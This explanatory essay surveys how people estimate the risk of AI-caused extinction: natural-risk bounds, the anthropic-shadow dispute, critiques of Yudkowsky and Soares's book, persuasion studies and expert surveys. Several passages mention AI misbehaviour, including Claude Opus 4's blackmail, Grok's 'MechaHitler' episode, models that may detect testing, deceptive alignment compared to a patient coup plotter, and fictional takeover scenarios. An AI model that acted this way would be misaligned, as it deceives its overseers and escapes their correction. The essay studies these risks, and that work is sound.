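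Knowledge of causes also explains why the 200,000-year record is of little help in predicting what AI will do. Computers have existed for only the last few decades of that time. Humanity's chance of surviving the Stone Age was the same whether advanced AI is harmless or deadly, so its survival then isn't evidence for either view.

### How long humanity has lasted

Humanity's long survival is good evidence about hazards that were there all along, such as asteroids, volcanoes and natural disease. *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction* (Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall, 2019) uses it to set an upper limit on the natural risk. The length of that survival reflects all these hazards together, including any that nobody has thought of, which adding up the known hazards would miss.

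Snyder-Beattie and colleagues assumed a constant extinction rate μ per year, so the chance of surviving *t* years is e^(−μ*t*). At a rate of 1 in 87,000 a year, humanity would have a one in ten chance of surviving 200,000 years. At 1 in 14,000, the chance would be about one in a million. They therefore conclude that the natural risk is likely below the first rate and almost certainly below the second. If the record starts two million years ago with the genus *Homo*, the first bound tightens to 1 in 870,000 a year.

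| Bound on the natural risk per year | Risk by 2100 |
|---|---|
| 1 in 14,000 (almost certain) | 0.5% |
| 1 in 87,000 (likely) | 0.09% |
| 1 in 870,000 (likely, counting all of *Homo*) | 0.009% |

These figures are upper bounds, and the true risk may be much lower. Other evidence is consistent with them. The highest extinction rate the researchers cite for a typical mammal is 1.8 per million species per year, or about a 1 in 560,000 chance for each species each year. Asteroids at least five kilometers wide hit Earth about once every six million years. Large volcanic eruptions may be more frequent, perhaps one every 17,000 years, but humanity survived the worst eruption of the past two million years, at Toba in Indonesia about 74,000 years ago.

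The bound leaves out human-made risks. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues think those risks are probably larger than the natural ones, though they admit that this judgment is much more speculative. They cite John F. Kennedy's estimate that the odds of nuclear war during the Cuban Missile Crisis were between one in three and even. If only one nuclear war in a thousand would end in extinction, the risk that year was more than four times their most cautious bound. Hubinger's estimate of about 1% a year is 140 times that bound, but it doesn't conflict with the bound because it covers a risk that no earlier generation faced.

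Some hazards are only partly natural, such as a new disease that modern travel could spread much further than before. The bound is still somewhat useful for these, because anyone who puts the extinction risk from natural disease above 1 in 1,000 a year has to explain how modern conditions made it at least 14 times worse.

### The anthropic shadow

A well-known objection to all such reasoning from survival is that people will always find that their ancestors survived, because if humanity had died out, nobody would be here to look at the record. Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010) argue in *Anthropic Shadow* that the record therefore makes deadly natural events look rarer than they are.

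Ćirković and colleagues give the example of a volcanic eruption on the scale of Toba that has a 50% chance of occurring in a given period and leaves survivors only 10% of the time. Out of a thousand planets facing this risk, 500 would have no eruption, 450 would have one and lose all their people, and 50 would have one and keep some survivors. People would remain on 550 planets, and they would find traces of an eruption on only 50 of them, or 9%. The true chance is 5.5 times as high. If nobody could survive an eruption, no one would ever find traces of one, and the paper says that for such events "we should have no confidence in historically based probability estimates". It applies the argument mainly to asteroids, supervolcanoes, exploding stars and solar flares, where the estimates depend largely on traces left on Earth.

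The arithmetic is correct, but in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* (2024), the philosopher Teruji Thomas argues that it is the wrong calculation. In the example, the 50% rate is known and used to work out what survivors will see, whereas real people have to estimate the rate from what they see. For them, survival is itself evidence that the rate is low, and Thomas argues that this exactly cancels the bias from only survivors being able to observe the record.

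Adding a thousand safer planets, where the chance of an eruption is only 10%, makes the cancellation visible:

| | No eruption | Eruption, survivors | Eruption, no survivors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 dangerous planets | 500 | 50 | 450 |
| 1,000 safer planets | 900 | 10 | 90 |

Of the 1,400 planets where people find no trace of an eruption, 900, or 64%, are the safer kind. That share would be the same if eruptions never killed anybody. People find traces on 60 planets, 50 of them dangerous and 10 safer, so the odds are five to one that someone who finds traces is on a dangerous planet. If eruptions were harmless, the numbers would be 500 and 100, which gives the same odds. People should therefore draw the same conclusion from the record however deadly eruptions are.

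People get a different answer only if they treat their own survival as guaranteed on both kinds of planet, and so as no evidence. They would then start at even odds and update only on the quiet record, which is slightly more common among survivors on the safer planets (99%) than on the dangerous ones (91%). That would put the chance of being on a safer planet at just 52%.

*Against Anthropic Shadow* tests this way of thinking with a game of Russian roulette. One gun fires 999 times in 1,000 and the other fires once in 1,000. A player picks one at random, pulls the trigger and lives. If survival were no evidence, it wouldn't matter which gun the player used for a second round. But players who keep the same gun survive both rounds about half the time, while those who switch survive both about once in 1,000. The post found only one way to defend the anthropic shadow, which was to assume that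 there are very many inhabited planets and that people should compare themselves only with observers at the same point in their own planet's history. Its author was "extremely uncertain" about the whole subject.

Survivorship bias is real in other settings, and Thomas explains the difference with an example about diet. A researcher who seeks out centenarians on a Mediterranean diet will find that none has had a fatal heart attack, but will learn nothing about the diet. If he had chosen the same people when they were young and all had reached 100, he would have learned a lot. To decide which case humanity's position resembles, Thomas imagines a Martian who studies Earth from a safe distance. Her existence never depended on Earth's volcanoes, so she can count the planet's long survival as evidence of safety. People on Earth have the same facts, so Thomas thinks they can too. The argument is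 persuasive, though he grants that his view depends on contested choices about how people should reason from their own existence.

The dispute over the anthropic shadow makes little difference to the bound on natural extinction. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues tried to correct for the shadow by modeling how long a species takes to become able to study its own past. In their simplest model, the correction always changed the bounds by less than a factor of two. Only models that made it almost impossible for a species to reach that stage early weakened the bounds substantially, and they found those models implausible. Thomas thinks they didn't need to correct for the shadow at all. The dispute matters even less for AI, because there is no long record that could be biased.

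### Starting from base rates or from the mechanism

Forecasters who start from base rates tend to give low estimates of the risk of AI catastrophe, while those who start from how AI could cause one tend to give high estimates. Much of the gap comes from what each side treats as the normal case.

The first group treats human survival as the normal case, because people respond to the harms that technologies cause. Extinction would also be very hard to bring about. *Extinction of the human species* notes that a catastrophe would have to kill virtually everyone across all the environments people live in, leave any survivors unable to sustain themselves or reproduce, and exceed humanity's ability to learn and respond. These forecasters start with a probability well below 1% and want strong evidence before they move far from it. The second group starts by supposing that the systems exist and then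 asks what would prevent a catastrophe. If no answer seems reliable, they treat catastrophe as the normal case and look for an explanation of how humanity could survive.

Base-rate forecasters suspect that the other forecasters have been swayed by a good story. People find it hard to assign a tiny probability to a vivid possibility, and some think it would be arrogant to try. titotal imagines a man who knows nothing about supervolcanoes and, out of humility, gives Yellowstone a 5% chance of a giant eruption in the next 50 years. The scientific estimate is about 1 in 14,000, so his guess is about 700 times too high.

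Ranking many risks by rough estimates makes the error worse. *Are top existential risk estimates 50,000 times too high?* (titotal, 2026) applies the optimizer's curse to such rankings. The top risk is likely to be there partly because its estimate was too high, and the most uncertain estimates have the most room for error. AI is near the top of many such lists and is among the hardest risks to estimate. That is a reason to lower the AI estimate, but nobody can know by how much without knowing how large the errors are.

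Mechanism forecasters answer that a base rate is only as reliable as its reference class, and that classing AI as "technology" gives a low number because it leaves out the feature that worries them. The sceptic titotal partly supports them. He writes that a trend line based on deaths caused by AI so far would probably give a very low chance of extinction, but that it would describe today's AI and not the future systems people fear. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor go further and argue that without a suitable reference class such estimates are too unreliable to guide policy, which would rule out low estimates as well as high ones.

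A forecaster can combine the two approaches by dividing their credence between reference classes. Suppose they think there is a 10% chance that AI will be like a more capable species, in which case the odds of human extinction by 2100 are even, and a 90% chance that it will be like other technologies, with almost no risk of extinction. The total risk is about 5%. If they give the species comparison only a 1% chance, the total is about 0.5%. Counting past events can't settle whether 10% or 1% is right, because the question is what kind of thing AI will be. A forecaster has to judge that from how the systems work and behave, so even a low estimate that starts from base rates depends on some view of the mechanism.

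## What makes the arguments convincing

Few people study for themselves how AI systems work, so most get their view of it from someone else's argument. The best-known argument is in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the 2025 book by Yudkowsky and Soares. Critics have examined it step by step, and researchers have measured how audiences respond to it and to shorter arguments of the same kind.

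### The argument of the book

Each premise sounds ordinary on its own. *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025) states MIRI's version of them without the book's parables: AI progress won't stop at the human level, a superintelligence will very likely act as though it has goals, those goals will very likely be the wrong ones, and building one with the wrong goals would be lethal. The first premise is easy to accept for anyone who has watched computers overtake people at chess and Go. The premise about wrong goals needs more support, since people who train dogs, for instance, mostly get the behavior they wanted.

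Yudkowsky and Soares support it by describing how companies make AI. Developers produce a modern system's behavior through gradient descent rather than writing it line by line. This procedure repeatedly nudges billions of numbers inside a network to improve its score on training examples. The finished system performs well, but nobody chose the numbers or can tell from them what the system will pursue. The book calls this "Grown, Not Crafted", the phrase that heads *Resources for Chapter 2* on its website.

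The next argument is an analogy with evolution, which Soares also explained on the podcast Clearer Thinking. Our ancestors' enjoyment of sweet and fatty foods led them to eat healthily. Later people invented Oreos and Doritos, and the same enjoyment led them to eat badly. A small gap between what people liked and what was good for them became a large one once technology gave them more options. Soares expects something similar with AI, so he doesn't think a model that is helpful today will stay helpful once it has more power.

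The junk food analogy is good support for the claim that training gives imperfect control. It gives much weaker support to the book's stronger claim, that a mature AI's preferences are "vanishingly unlikely to be aligned with our own". Junk food is a fairly mild departure from what evolution selected for, and there are still more than eight billion people. A reader who has accepted the first claim may not notice how much more evidence the second one needs. *Review of If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, posted on the Effective Altruism Forum, calls this central premise "barely justified". The reviewer also asks why people wouldn't notice serious misalignment before it became deadly.

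Yudkowsky and Soares answer that there will be only one try. They argue that engineers can test their methods only before AI is able to kill everyone, while people can still survive a failure, but that the methods have to work afterward, when people couldn't survive one. One of their book's three parts is a story about a fictional AI called Sable, which illustrates how a superintelligence might defeat humanity.

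A reviewer for Lawfare found the prose persuasive but thought the book left open how hard alignment is, whether a misaligned AI would win, and what will happen before the first superhuman system exists. The first two questions correspond roughly to Carlsmith's third and fifth premises, and he gave each premise a probability of 40%.

The book's confidence is part of its appeal. In *Book Review*, the blogger Scott Alexander recalls asking MIRI why he should fund it instead of better-connected groups. MIRI answered "moral clarity". Alexander adds that most people in AI safety, himself included, are uncertain and confused. Donors and readers would understandably prefer clarity, but clarity isn't evidence that a view is correct.

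### "Unfalsifiable stories of doom" and the replies

The most detailed attack on the book's reasoning is *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, by Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), who founded Mechanize, a company that aims to automate work with AI. Readers replied on internet forums, and one, who signs as S.K., annotated almost the whole essay on LessWrong, a forum where many people worry about AI.

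Barnett and colleagues complain that the book's main chapter on misalignment cites effectively no experiments, while spending about 800 words on a dialogue between two aliens and more than 1,400 on an invented company's AI called Mink. They ask only for a theory that makes testable predictions about systems that come before superintelligence. A reader of their essay on the Effective Altruism Forum replied that many of these arguments have to be logical, because the dangerous behavior may not appear until systems are very capable. If a person can already think of a way to deceive the people training an AI, a superhuman model might think of one too. That is a good reason to investigate the possibility, but it can't justify near certainty, because the conclusion is only as reliable as the argument's premises.

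*The bad behavior looks human.* Yudkowsky and Soares list six kinds of misconduct as signs of "alien drives", including blackmail by Claude Opus 4 and the episode in which Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, called itself "MechaHitler". Barnett and colleagues reply that all of it is recognizably human, noting that Hitler was a real person. S.K. offers a stranger example, GPT-4o's obsession with spirals, but adds that human drives wouldn't be reassuring either. Aligning a superintelligence might then be as hard as keeping the Germans from embracing Nazism. Another reader called alien preferences a distraction, because one selfish human with superhuman abilities would be dangerous enough. S.K. and this reader have the stronger argument. Barnett and colleagues weaken the book's account of where bad goals come from, but a system with familiar human faults could still do great harm.

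*The theory fits any observation.* According to Yudkowsky and Soares, a chatbot's friendliness is weak evidence about its motives because its makers trained it until it acted friendly. Barnett and colleagues compare this to suspecting that a coworker who brings in homemade cookies is trying to poison the office. But we trust coworkers because we have long experience of them and poisonings are very rare, and we have no such experience with superintelligent AI. S.K. points out that no current model could take over or survive without people, so a hostile one would gain nothing by trying. If so, both sides expect mostly friendly models for now, and pleasant conversations with them are little evidence for either view.

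Barnett and colleagues are more convincing when they criticize the theory's record. They say Yudkowsky and Soares did not foresee language models, or how easily developers could make such capable systems behave well, and then maintained that their theory had always been compatible with these facts. Fitting the facts doesn't count in a theory's favor unless its proponents say in advance which facts would count against it.

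*Evolution is the wrong comparison.* Natural selection can change only the genome, which holds much less information than a brain and nothing that an animal learns in its lifetime. Gradient descent adjusts every connection in the network directly. Barnett and colleagues therefore think human learning is a closer parallel. They argue that a child who grows up where everybody condemns lending at interest will almost certainly condemn it too. S.K. objects that this works less well for extramarital sex. Both examples seem fair. Upbringing is better at teaching people what their society condemns than at stopping them from doing it, and companies need AI systems to act on good values as well as recite them. Still, adultery is very different from the unpredictable, inhuman motives that the book describes.

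Barnett and colleagues expect developers to get many tries at fixing AI systems, because they doubt that there will be a sharp line between systems that are easy to switch off and systems that can take over the world. They note that Microsoft is too powerful for anyone to switch off easily, yet it can't take over the world. They expect AI systems to spend a long time in that middle range, where developers can find problems and fix them. OpenAI's models became far more controllable this way between GPT-1 and GPT-5. S.K. responds with *AI 2027*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, in which a company improves one model after another and overlooks the misalignment because it can't follow the models' reasoning. The scenario is fictional, so it isn't evidence about real companies. S.K.'s better point is that today's models can probably tell when someone is testing them,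 which makes good behavior in tests less informative.

An AI's power can also grow gradually while its incentive to rebel changes suddenly. An army officer who would join a coup only if it were sure to succeed may serve loyally for 30 years, and watching him for another ten wouldn't expose him. Repeated testing removes the faults that show up early, so the main question is whether the dangerous faults would show up early too.

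Barnett and colleagues finally object that the book resembles theology, with long chains of abstract reasoning about ultrapowerful beings and a choice between alignment and extinction. S.K. answers that anyone who rejects the argument has to show that such beings are impossible or easy to align. That misplaces the burden of proof, because people can find a premise unproven without being able to disprove it. But a resemblance to theology doesn't show that any of the premises is false. Taken together, the criticisms are a strong case against a probability of catastrophe near 100% and a much weaker one against 10%.

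### How Gowers changed his mind

In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?* (2026), Timothy Gowers, a British mathematician and Fields medalist, gives a candid account of being persuaded. He divides debates like this one into layers. The bottom layer is the arguments that occur to people when they first think about an issue. Next come the standard rejoinders, then the rejoinders to those, and so on. He concludes that until recently, all his reasons for dismissing the risk came from the bottom layer.

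One sceptic debated Yudkowsky in January 2025, in a three-hour recorded conversation that nobody released. His main argument was that an AI would need to have wants before it could want to kill everyone, and he doubted that it would have any. Boudry still defends a similar position in *What Does AI Want?*, and his short answer to the title's question is "nothing much". Believers usually reply that a system can steer toward an outcome without feeling anything about it. The program that beat Garry Kasparov at chess, for example, had no desire to win. Sceptics can point out that the program steered only within chess, toward a goal its programmers had fixed, and believers can respond that companies now sell agents that carry out long tasks in the outside world.

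Gowers admits he had avoided the subject, partly because he feared being convinced. He wondered how he could look his one-year-old grandson in the face if he came to believe there was a 30% chance of extinction within five years and did little about it. Years earlier, he had avoided Peter Singer's *Animal Liberation* after hearing that nobody could read it and keep eating meat.

Other mathematicians got Gowers interested in AI risk. Jacob Tsimerman, who had just won a Fields Medal and announced that he was leaving mathematical research for AI safety, invited him onto the advisory panel of a new institute. Gowers accepted and decided to think harder about the question. At a conference dinner, a colleague who had also turned to AI safety gave him a copy of the book. He finished it within 24 hours and thought it better than the reviews had led him to expect. He now takes the risk seriously but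 describes himself as "far too uncertain" to recommend any particular position. He mainly wants people who dismiss the danger to know that their first objections have answers, and that they need to respond to those answers.

Gowers's case shows that a very able person can dismiss the risk for reasons he later finds shallow. But he had joined the panel before he read the book, and the colleagues who drew him in were already worried. The layers of argument also have no obvious end. A person who stops partway will tend to agree with the last layer they read, and even a sceptic with the better case can seem to have lost at the second layer.

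### Experiments on persuasion

In 2024 the research group AI Impacts polled about 570 Americans and found that the last word matters a good deal. In *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument*, participants gave a probability that very advanced AI would cause human extinction or substantial disempowerment, read one of eleven short arguments, rated it, and gave a probability again.

In the main poll, of 500 people, 20% raised their estimate, 15% lowered it and the rest didn't change it. The average rose by about 1.3 percentage points. In other rounds, AI Impacts listed counterarguments under each argument. Of the 40 people who saw them, 21 lowered their estimate and 7 raised it, although many said the argument was fairly compelling. A commenter suggested adding a response to each counterargument, but thought this might reverse the result again.

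One of the eleven arguments was a dummy. It was introduced as a reason to think AI might threaten humanity, but its only claim was that AI might contribute a lot to music production. Participants rated it the third most compelling, though it was the third worst at raising estimates. People may therefore call an argument for AI risk compelling without meaning much by it.

The argument from expert opinion raised estimates least, which is surprising given how often campaigners use it. The same commenter plausibly attributed this to the text's mention of experts who put the chance of extinction at around 5%. The median participant had started at 11%, so anyone who deferred to the experts would have lowered their estimate. The most effective arguments were about human processes getting out of control, such as dangerous tools and the speed of change. Arguments about hostile new agents, which are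 closer to the book's case, did less well. With only about 45 people per argument, though, the exact ranking could easily be due to chance.

A live event in March 2026 seems to have had a larger effect. Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, surveyed the audience at a Harvard book talk. Soares spoke for about 13 minutes, then Greg Kestin, a Harvard physicist, questioned him for about 35 and put counterarguments to him, and the audience asked questions at the end. Among the 89 people whose answers the researchers could match, the mean probability of extinction or similarly severe disempowerment rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. The change depended on how much people said they already knew about the subject:

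| Prior familiarity | People | Moved up | Moved down | Mean change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |

(One more person had heard nothing about it before.)

The 20% of experts who moved down were two people, too few for the table to show that experts find the case weak. Kestin and Soares suggest that the experts may have given more weight to the counterarguments. Or the experts may have heard all the arguments before, in which case their views would have stayed the same whether the arguments were good or bad.

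The study had no control group, such as people who heard a sceptic or an unrelated lecture. In the AI Impacts poll, 35% of people changed their answer after reading a few lines, so some movement is normal when people answer the same question twice. At Harvard 29 people moved up and 6 moved down, which is too lopsided to be random variation, but the cause could have been the reasoning, the speaker's manner or a wish to give the answer that seemed expected. Anonymous polling reduces the pressure to give an expected answer but does not remove it. The researchers also asked about prior familiarity only after the talk, when people impressed by it might have felt that they had known little beforehand.

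The audience was unusual too. People chose to attend a talk on a book called *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and half came in with estimates of 40–60% or higher. Before the talk, 93% agreed that preventing extinction from AI should be a global priority, compared with 70% of American voters in a 2023 poll. Soares gave the talk and co-wrote both the book and the study, and the study's other co-author moderated the event. They report the method and its limitations openly, and the arithmetic is easy to check, but an independent team might have chosen a different comparison. The result also can't show how a sceptical audience would respond.

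Specialists are harder to persuade. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) reports a survey of 111 people with training or professional experience in machine learning. Each read one of four passages, chosen at random. Three were warnings, by the AI researcher Stuart Russell, the computer scientist Bill Joy and the former OpenAI employee Leopold Aschenbrenner, and the fourth was a *Wired* article that didn't mention extinction. Respondents liked Russell's passage best, but none of the passages had a clear effect on their beliefs. Several complained about extrapolation from graphs, and one saw "no evidence, just the usual dramatic narrativization of events". Long structured debates have had similarly little effect on experienced forecasters.

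Of the experts in the sample, 37% agreed that future AIs would be tools without goals, 35% that people could always turn them off, and 43% that others overstate the risk of catastrophe. Those who agreed with the first claim also tended to agree with the other two. Yet 77% of the whole sample agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, so many of the sceptics evidently take the subject seriously.

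Field found that the least worried experts tended to know the least about safety research. Only 21% of the sample knew the term "instrumental convergence" well or fairly well. It means the tendency of agents with very different goals to seek some of the same things, such as their own survival. Among those who knew about "scalable oversight", which means ways of supervising systems more capable than people, 15% thought that we can always just turn an AI off, compared with 41% of the others.

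Field suggests that some scepticism comes from unfamiliarity with the research. That may be true, but worried people also have more reason to read about safety. Similarly, people who can define transubstantiation are more likely to be Catholic, but that isn't evidence for the doctrine. The correlations are also modest. Familiarity with instrumental convergence had a correlation of −0.23 with the belief that others overstate the risks, which accounts for about 5% of the variation in that belief. At Harvard, familiarity had no significant relationship with people's estimates before the talk. Field's most worried respondents also knew slightly less about ordinary machine learning, so each side can accuse the other of being unfamiliar with relevant research.

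### Vivid stories and unimaginable events

The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman showed in the early 1980s that adding detail to a story can make it seem more likely. This is an error, because every added detail is one more thing that has to be true. For any two events,

P(A and B) ≤ P(A).

In one experiment, 115 professional analysts at a 1982 forecasting conference estimated the probability of events in 1983. Half estimated the probability of a complete break in diplomatic relations between the United States and the Soviet Union. The other half estimated the probability that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that such a break would also occur. The typical answer was 0.14% for the break alone and 0.47% for the invasion and the break, more than three times as high, even though both events together can't be more likely than the break alone. The invasion gave the analysts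 a reason for the break, which made the break easier to imagine.

In *Will We All Go Together When We Go?*, the Harvard psychologist Steven Pinker (2026) ridicules an ending of *AI 2027* that has many such details. An AI called Consensus-1 covers the prairies with factories, releases a dozen biological weapons in mid-2030, lets them spread silently, triggers them with a chemical spray and sends drones after the survivors. That exact sequence of events is surely very improbable, but AI could still kill everyone in some other way even if every detail is wrong.

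Whether a story like this should change a reader's estimate depends on what the reader already believed. Someone who thought AI had no means of killing everyone might reasonably learn something from one coherent account of how it could. But if a reader already accepted that a superintelligence would find a way, the story shouldn't change their estimate at all, and if it does, its vividness is probably responsible. The 1982 experiment is ambiguous in a similar way. The analysts who read about Poland may have given too high a probability, or the others may have given one that was too low because they hadn't thought of a cause.

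Sceptics also have a persuasive technique, which is to list ways the danger might not materialize. In *AI Doomerism as Science Fiction*, Hanania lists eight, with probabilities he says he made up. He gives, for example, a 25% chance that extra intelligence brings sharply diminishing returns and a 30% chance that alignment proves trivial. If eight such possibilities were independent and each had a 25% chance, the chance of catastrophe would be 0.75⁸, or about 10%. This is the multiple-stage method again, and Yudkowsky's objections to it still apply.

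Some biases also lead people to neglect real dangers. Yudkowsky's 2008 chapter *Cognitive Biases Potentially Affecting Judgment of Global Risks* describes several. People judge how likely something is partly by how easily they can recall examples, and nobody can recall a human extinction. He cites research on flood plains, where residents prepared for floods like the ones they had seen but struggled to imagine worse ones. People also respond poorly to scale. In one study, different groups would pay on average $80 to save 2,000 birds, $78 to save 20,000 and $88 to save 200,000. People also take cues from each other. When smoke began to fill a room, 75% of people who were alone reported it, but only 10% did so when two others in the room ignored it.

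Insensitivity to scale affects how much people care about a danger more than how likely they think it is. Having no similar disaster to recall and seeing others stay calm could distort the probability estimate itself. But the Americans whom AI Impacts polled gave a median estimate of 11% before they read any argument, which doesn't suggest that they were ignoring the risk. The commenter on those polls doubted that they meant it, since the world would look different if the typical person really expected a one-in-nine chance of extinction. Nobody has measured whether vivid stories inflate estimates of AI risk more than lack of precedent lowers them. Yudkowsky knew about both effects. His 2008 chapter discusses the experiment with the forecasters, and 17 years later he and Soares devoted one of the three parts of their book to a story.

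### Why a belief spreads and whether it is true

Arguments about AI risk often turn into arguments about the people who believe in it. In September 2026, Alexander challenged Pinker to a public debate, accusing him of claiming, or sharing posts that claimed, that people who fear AI do so because they are male and shouldn't be trusted because they live unconventionally. In *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander* (2026), Pinker denied attacking anyone personally but stood by his view that most of the AI risk scenarios are preposterous.

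Pinker thinks that forecasters of doom treat intelligence as a single quantity that they can extrapolate without limit, whereas he sees any intelligent system as good at some problems and bad at others. Alexander (2026), in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, replied that GPT-6 is plainly more intelligent than GPT-3, and that nobody has a good reason to expect progress to stop just short of the human level. He also quoted Pinker's doubts about further progress from 2019, 2022 and 2023, which later models had made out of date. Alexander has much the stronger case on whether progress will continue. But his reply supports the premise that AI will surpass people, and someone could accept all of it and still doubt that such an AI would have lethal goals.

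Another common explanation for the belief is commercial. Ball, in *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, calls AI doom a story that the AI industry has imposed. Green (2026), in *Open letter from Fellows of the Royal Society on AI existential risk*, reports that 42 mathematicians wrote to the society's president partly to counter that suspicion, since mathematicians can see for themselves how fast AI is developing. Their letter is useful evidence about the speed of AI progress in mathematics, but they have no similar firsthand view of what goals future systems will have.

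If people would believe in AI doom whether or not it were true, the number of believers is no evidence for it. Explaining the belief this way can only remove one reason to believe, not give a reason to disbelieve. The same kind of explanation applies to sceptics. The founders of Mechanize have a business to protect, and Gowers had a grandson he didn't want to worry about.

Some alarming ideas never catch on. In the 19th century, intellectuals discussed the "coal question", the fear that coal would run out and industrial civilization would collapse with it. According to Palladium's *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse* (2026), this fear made almost no impression on the public. The public was right not to worry, though probably not because it foresaw the rise of oil.

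## Surveys of experts, forecasters and AI models

Surveying many people can cancel out some of the quirks of any one forecaster. In mid-2026 the median expert on a panel that regularly forecasts the effects of AI gave a 5% chance that AI would cause a global catastrophe by 2100. Other surveys about AI disasters have produced figures several times higher, and one produced a figure more than a million times lower. Much of the difference comes from which questions were asked and how, and some comes from who chose to answer.

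### An expert panel's forecasts

The Forecasting Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies forecasting, runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). The panel started in 2025 with about 340 experts, 60 superforecasters and 1,400 members of the American public. The largest group of experts, 119 people, worked in AI policy, and the rest were computer scientists, economists and people in the AI industry.

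In the ninth survey, from 19 May to 10 June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked how likely AI is to directly cause a global catastrophe, defined as one that kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years. The institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gives the experts' median forecasts assuming slow or rapid AI progress, and its *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) gives the medians without either assumption.

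| Assumption | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI progress is slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| None | 0.3% | 2% | 5% |
| AI progress is rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

In the slow scenario, AI is only a capable assistant in 2030, while in the rapid one it can match or surpass the best humans at mental and physical tasks. Readers who expect rapid progress can compare their own estimates with the bottom row. Optimists and pessimists on the panel agreed that faster progress would leave society less time to adapt, but disagreed about whether a smaller disaster would prompt governments to act before a larger one killed a tenth of humanity.

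Simply averaging the other two rows does not give the middle row, because the right weights depend on how likely each scenario is. The institute had asked experts to predict what share of the panel would say in 2030 that the rapid scenario was the closest match. The panel's first report described the result as a 23% chance of rapid progress by 2030, which would have supplied one of the weights. But a predicted share is not a probability. A person can expect a party to get 23% of the vote without giving it a 23% chance of winning. The institute corrected its wording after readers pointed this out.

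The median estimate of the probability of a catastrophe of the same size from any cause by 2100 was 10%. The median expert attributed about two thirds of the total risk to AI if AI progress is rapid, and roughly 30% if it is slow. Some panelists found it hard to imagine a future catastrophe in which AI played no part, while others thought the dangers that don't involve AI were substantial on their own. So part of the disagreement is about when a catastrophe counts as caused by AI.

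These figures are for global catastrophe, not existential catastrophe, so none of them is a p(doom). Rapid extinction would count as both, though, so anyone who accepts Hubinger's "greater than" 10% within a decade must put the chance of a global catastrophe by 2036 at least that high. The median expert put the chance of a global catastrophe by 2050 at 2%.

The panel also forecast a much smaller event, in which AI kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage by 2050. The median expert put the probability at 62%, the median superforecaster at 70%, and the public at 35%. Most of the experts evidently expect AI to cause harm on this scale, but not harm that reaches a tenth of the world's population.

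### Who answers a survey

Before LEAP, the source usually cited for expert opinion was the Expert Survey on Progress in AI, which Katja Grace of AI Impacts has led since 2016. For the 2023 edition, her team wrote to about 20,000 researchers who had published at six leading venues, and 2,778 replied. One version of the question asked for the probability that AI would cause human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment", without setting a deadline. The median answer was 5%, and the mean was 16.2% because a minority gave very high numbers. These answers are now three years old and are best read as a record of what researchers thought in 2023.

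AI Impacts randomly assigned respondents to one of three versions of the question. The median answer was 5% with or without a 100-year limit. The version about human inability to control AI had a median of 10%, although loss of control is only one of the ways AI could cause such an outcome. Naming a cause seems to have made the outcome look more likely, as with the analysts who read in 1982 about a possible invasion of Poland.

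Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, read the survey questions and declined to take part. He explained in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* that many of them seemed to take the doomers' perspective, and he doubted that most respondents were doing a careful risk analysis. Some questions told respondents to assume that people will eventually build machines able to outperform humans at every task, which not every researcher accepts. Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher in Amsterdam, answered the survey but later regretted it because it asked about extinction without specifying how it would happen.

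Dietterich's complaint about the assumption applies to the question about "extremely bad" outcomes, not the one about extinction or disempowerment. The median was 5% for both, so the assumption probably made little difference. But if many sceptics refused as he did, the remaining respondents would be more worried than the field as a whole.

Grace answers this charge in AI Impacts' *FAQ*. The survey's 15% response rate is typical for a survey of its size. The invitation described the topic only as "the future of AI progress", and 95% of those who answered at least one question reached the end, so few people can have quit partway through because they disliked the questions. She also looked separately at respondents who had thought little or not at all about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines, who are unlikely to have taken part out of fear of AI. Their median was also 5%.

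The last check is the most convincing, but it also supports another of Dietterich's points. If people who have barely thought about a question give the same answer as everyone else, that answer may not reflect much analysis by anyone.

Deliberate refusals probably didn't move the median much. Based on a tiny informal poll, Grace suggested that people who avoided the survey because of their opinions could make up 10% of non-respondents, though she thinks that unlikely. They would then be 8.5% of everyone invited. If all of them would have answered close to zero, and the other non-respondents resembled the people who replied, the true median would fall at about the 45th percentile of the actual answers, which was still 5%. The 85% who didn't reply could still differ from those who did in some way nobody has measured. Margaret Mitchell of the AI company Hugging Face, who ignored her invitation,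 suspects that junior researchers reply more often because they get less email.

Selection has a much larger effect when organizers recruit from a community that is worried about AI. In February 2026, leaders and prominent thinkers in AI safety and existential risk answered a survey before a meeting in their field. Among the 59 who agreed to share their answers, the median probability of human extinction or permanent disempowerment by 2100 was 25%. Epoch AI, a research group, describes a survey about AI progress in which three quarters of the participants gave a probability of more than 10% to outcomes as bad as extinction. It says the participants were junior AI professionals whose views are fairly common in the AI safety community. Both surveys are informative about those groups but not about AI researchers in general.

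A team at University College London asked researchers, "What worries you most about AI?" O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) report answers from more than 4,000 people in *What are AI researchers worried about?* Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* presents the result as evidence that most researchers are not preoccupied with extinction. According to Tech Brew (2025), 54% thought AI had more benefits than risks, 33% thought the two were about equal, and 9% saw more risks. The survey ran in the summer of 2024, and Grace points out that only 4% of those contacted responded.

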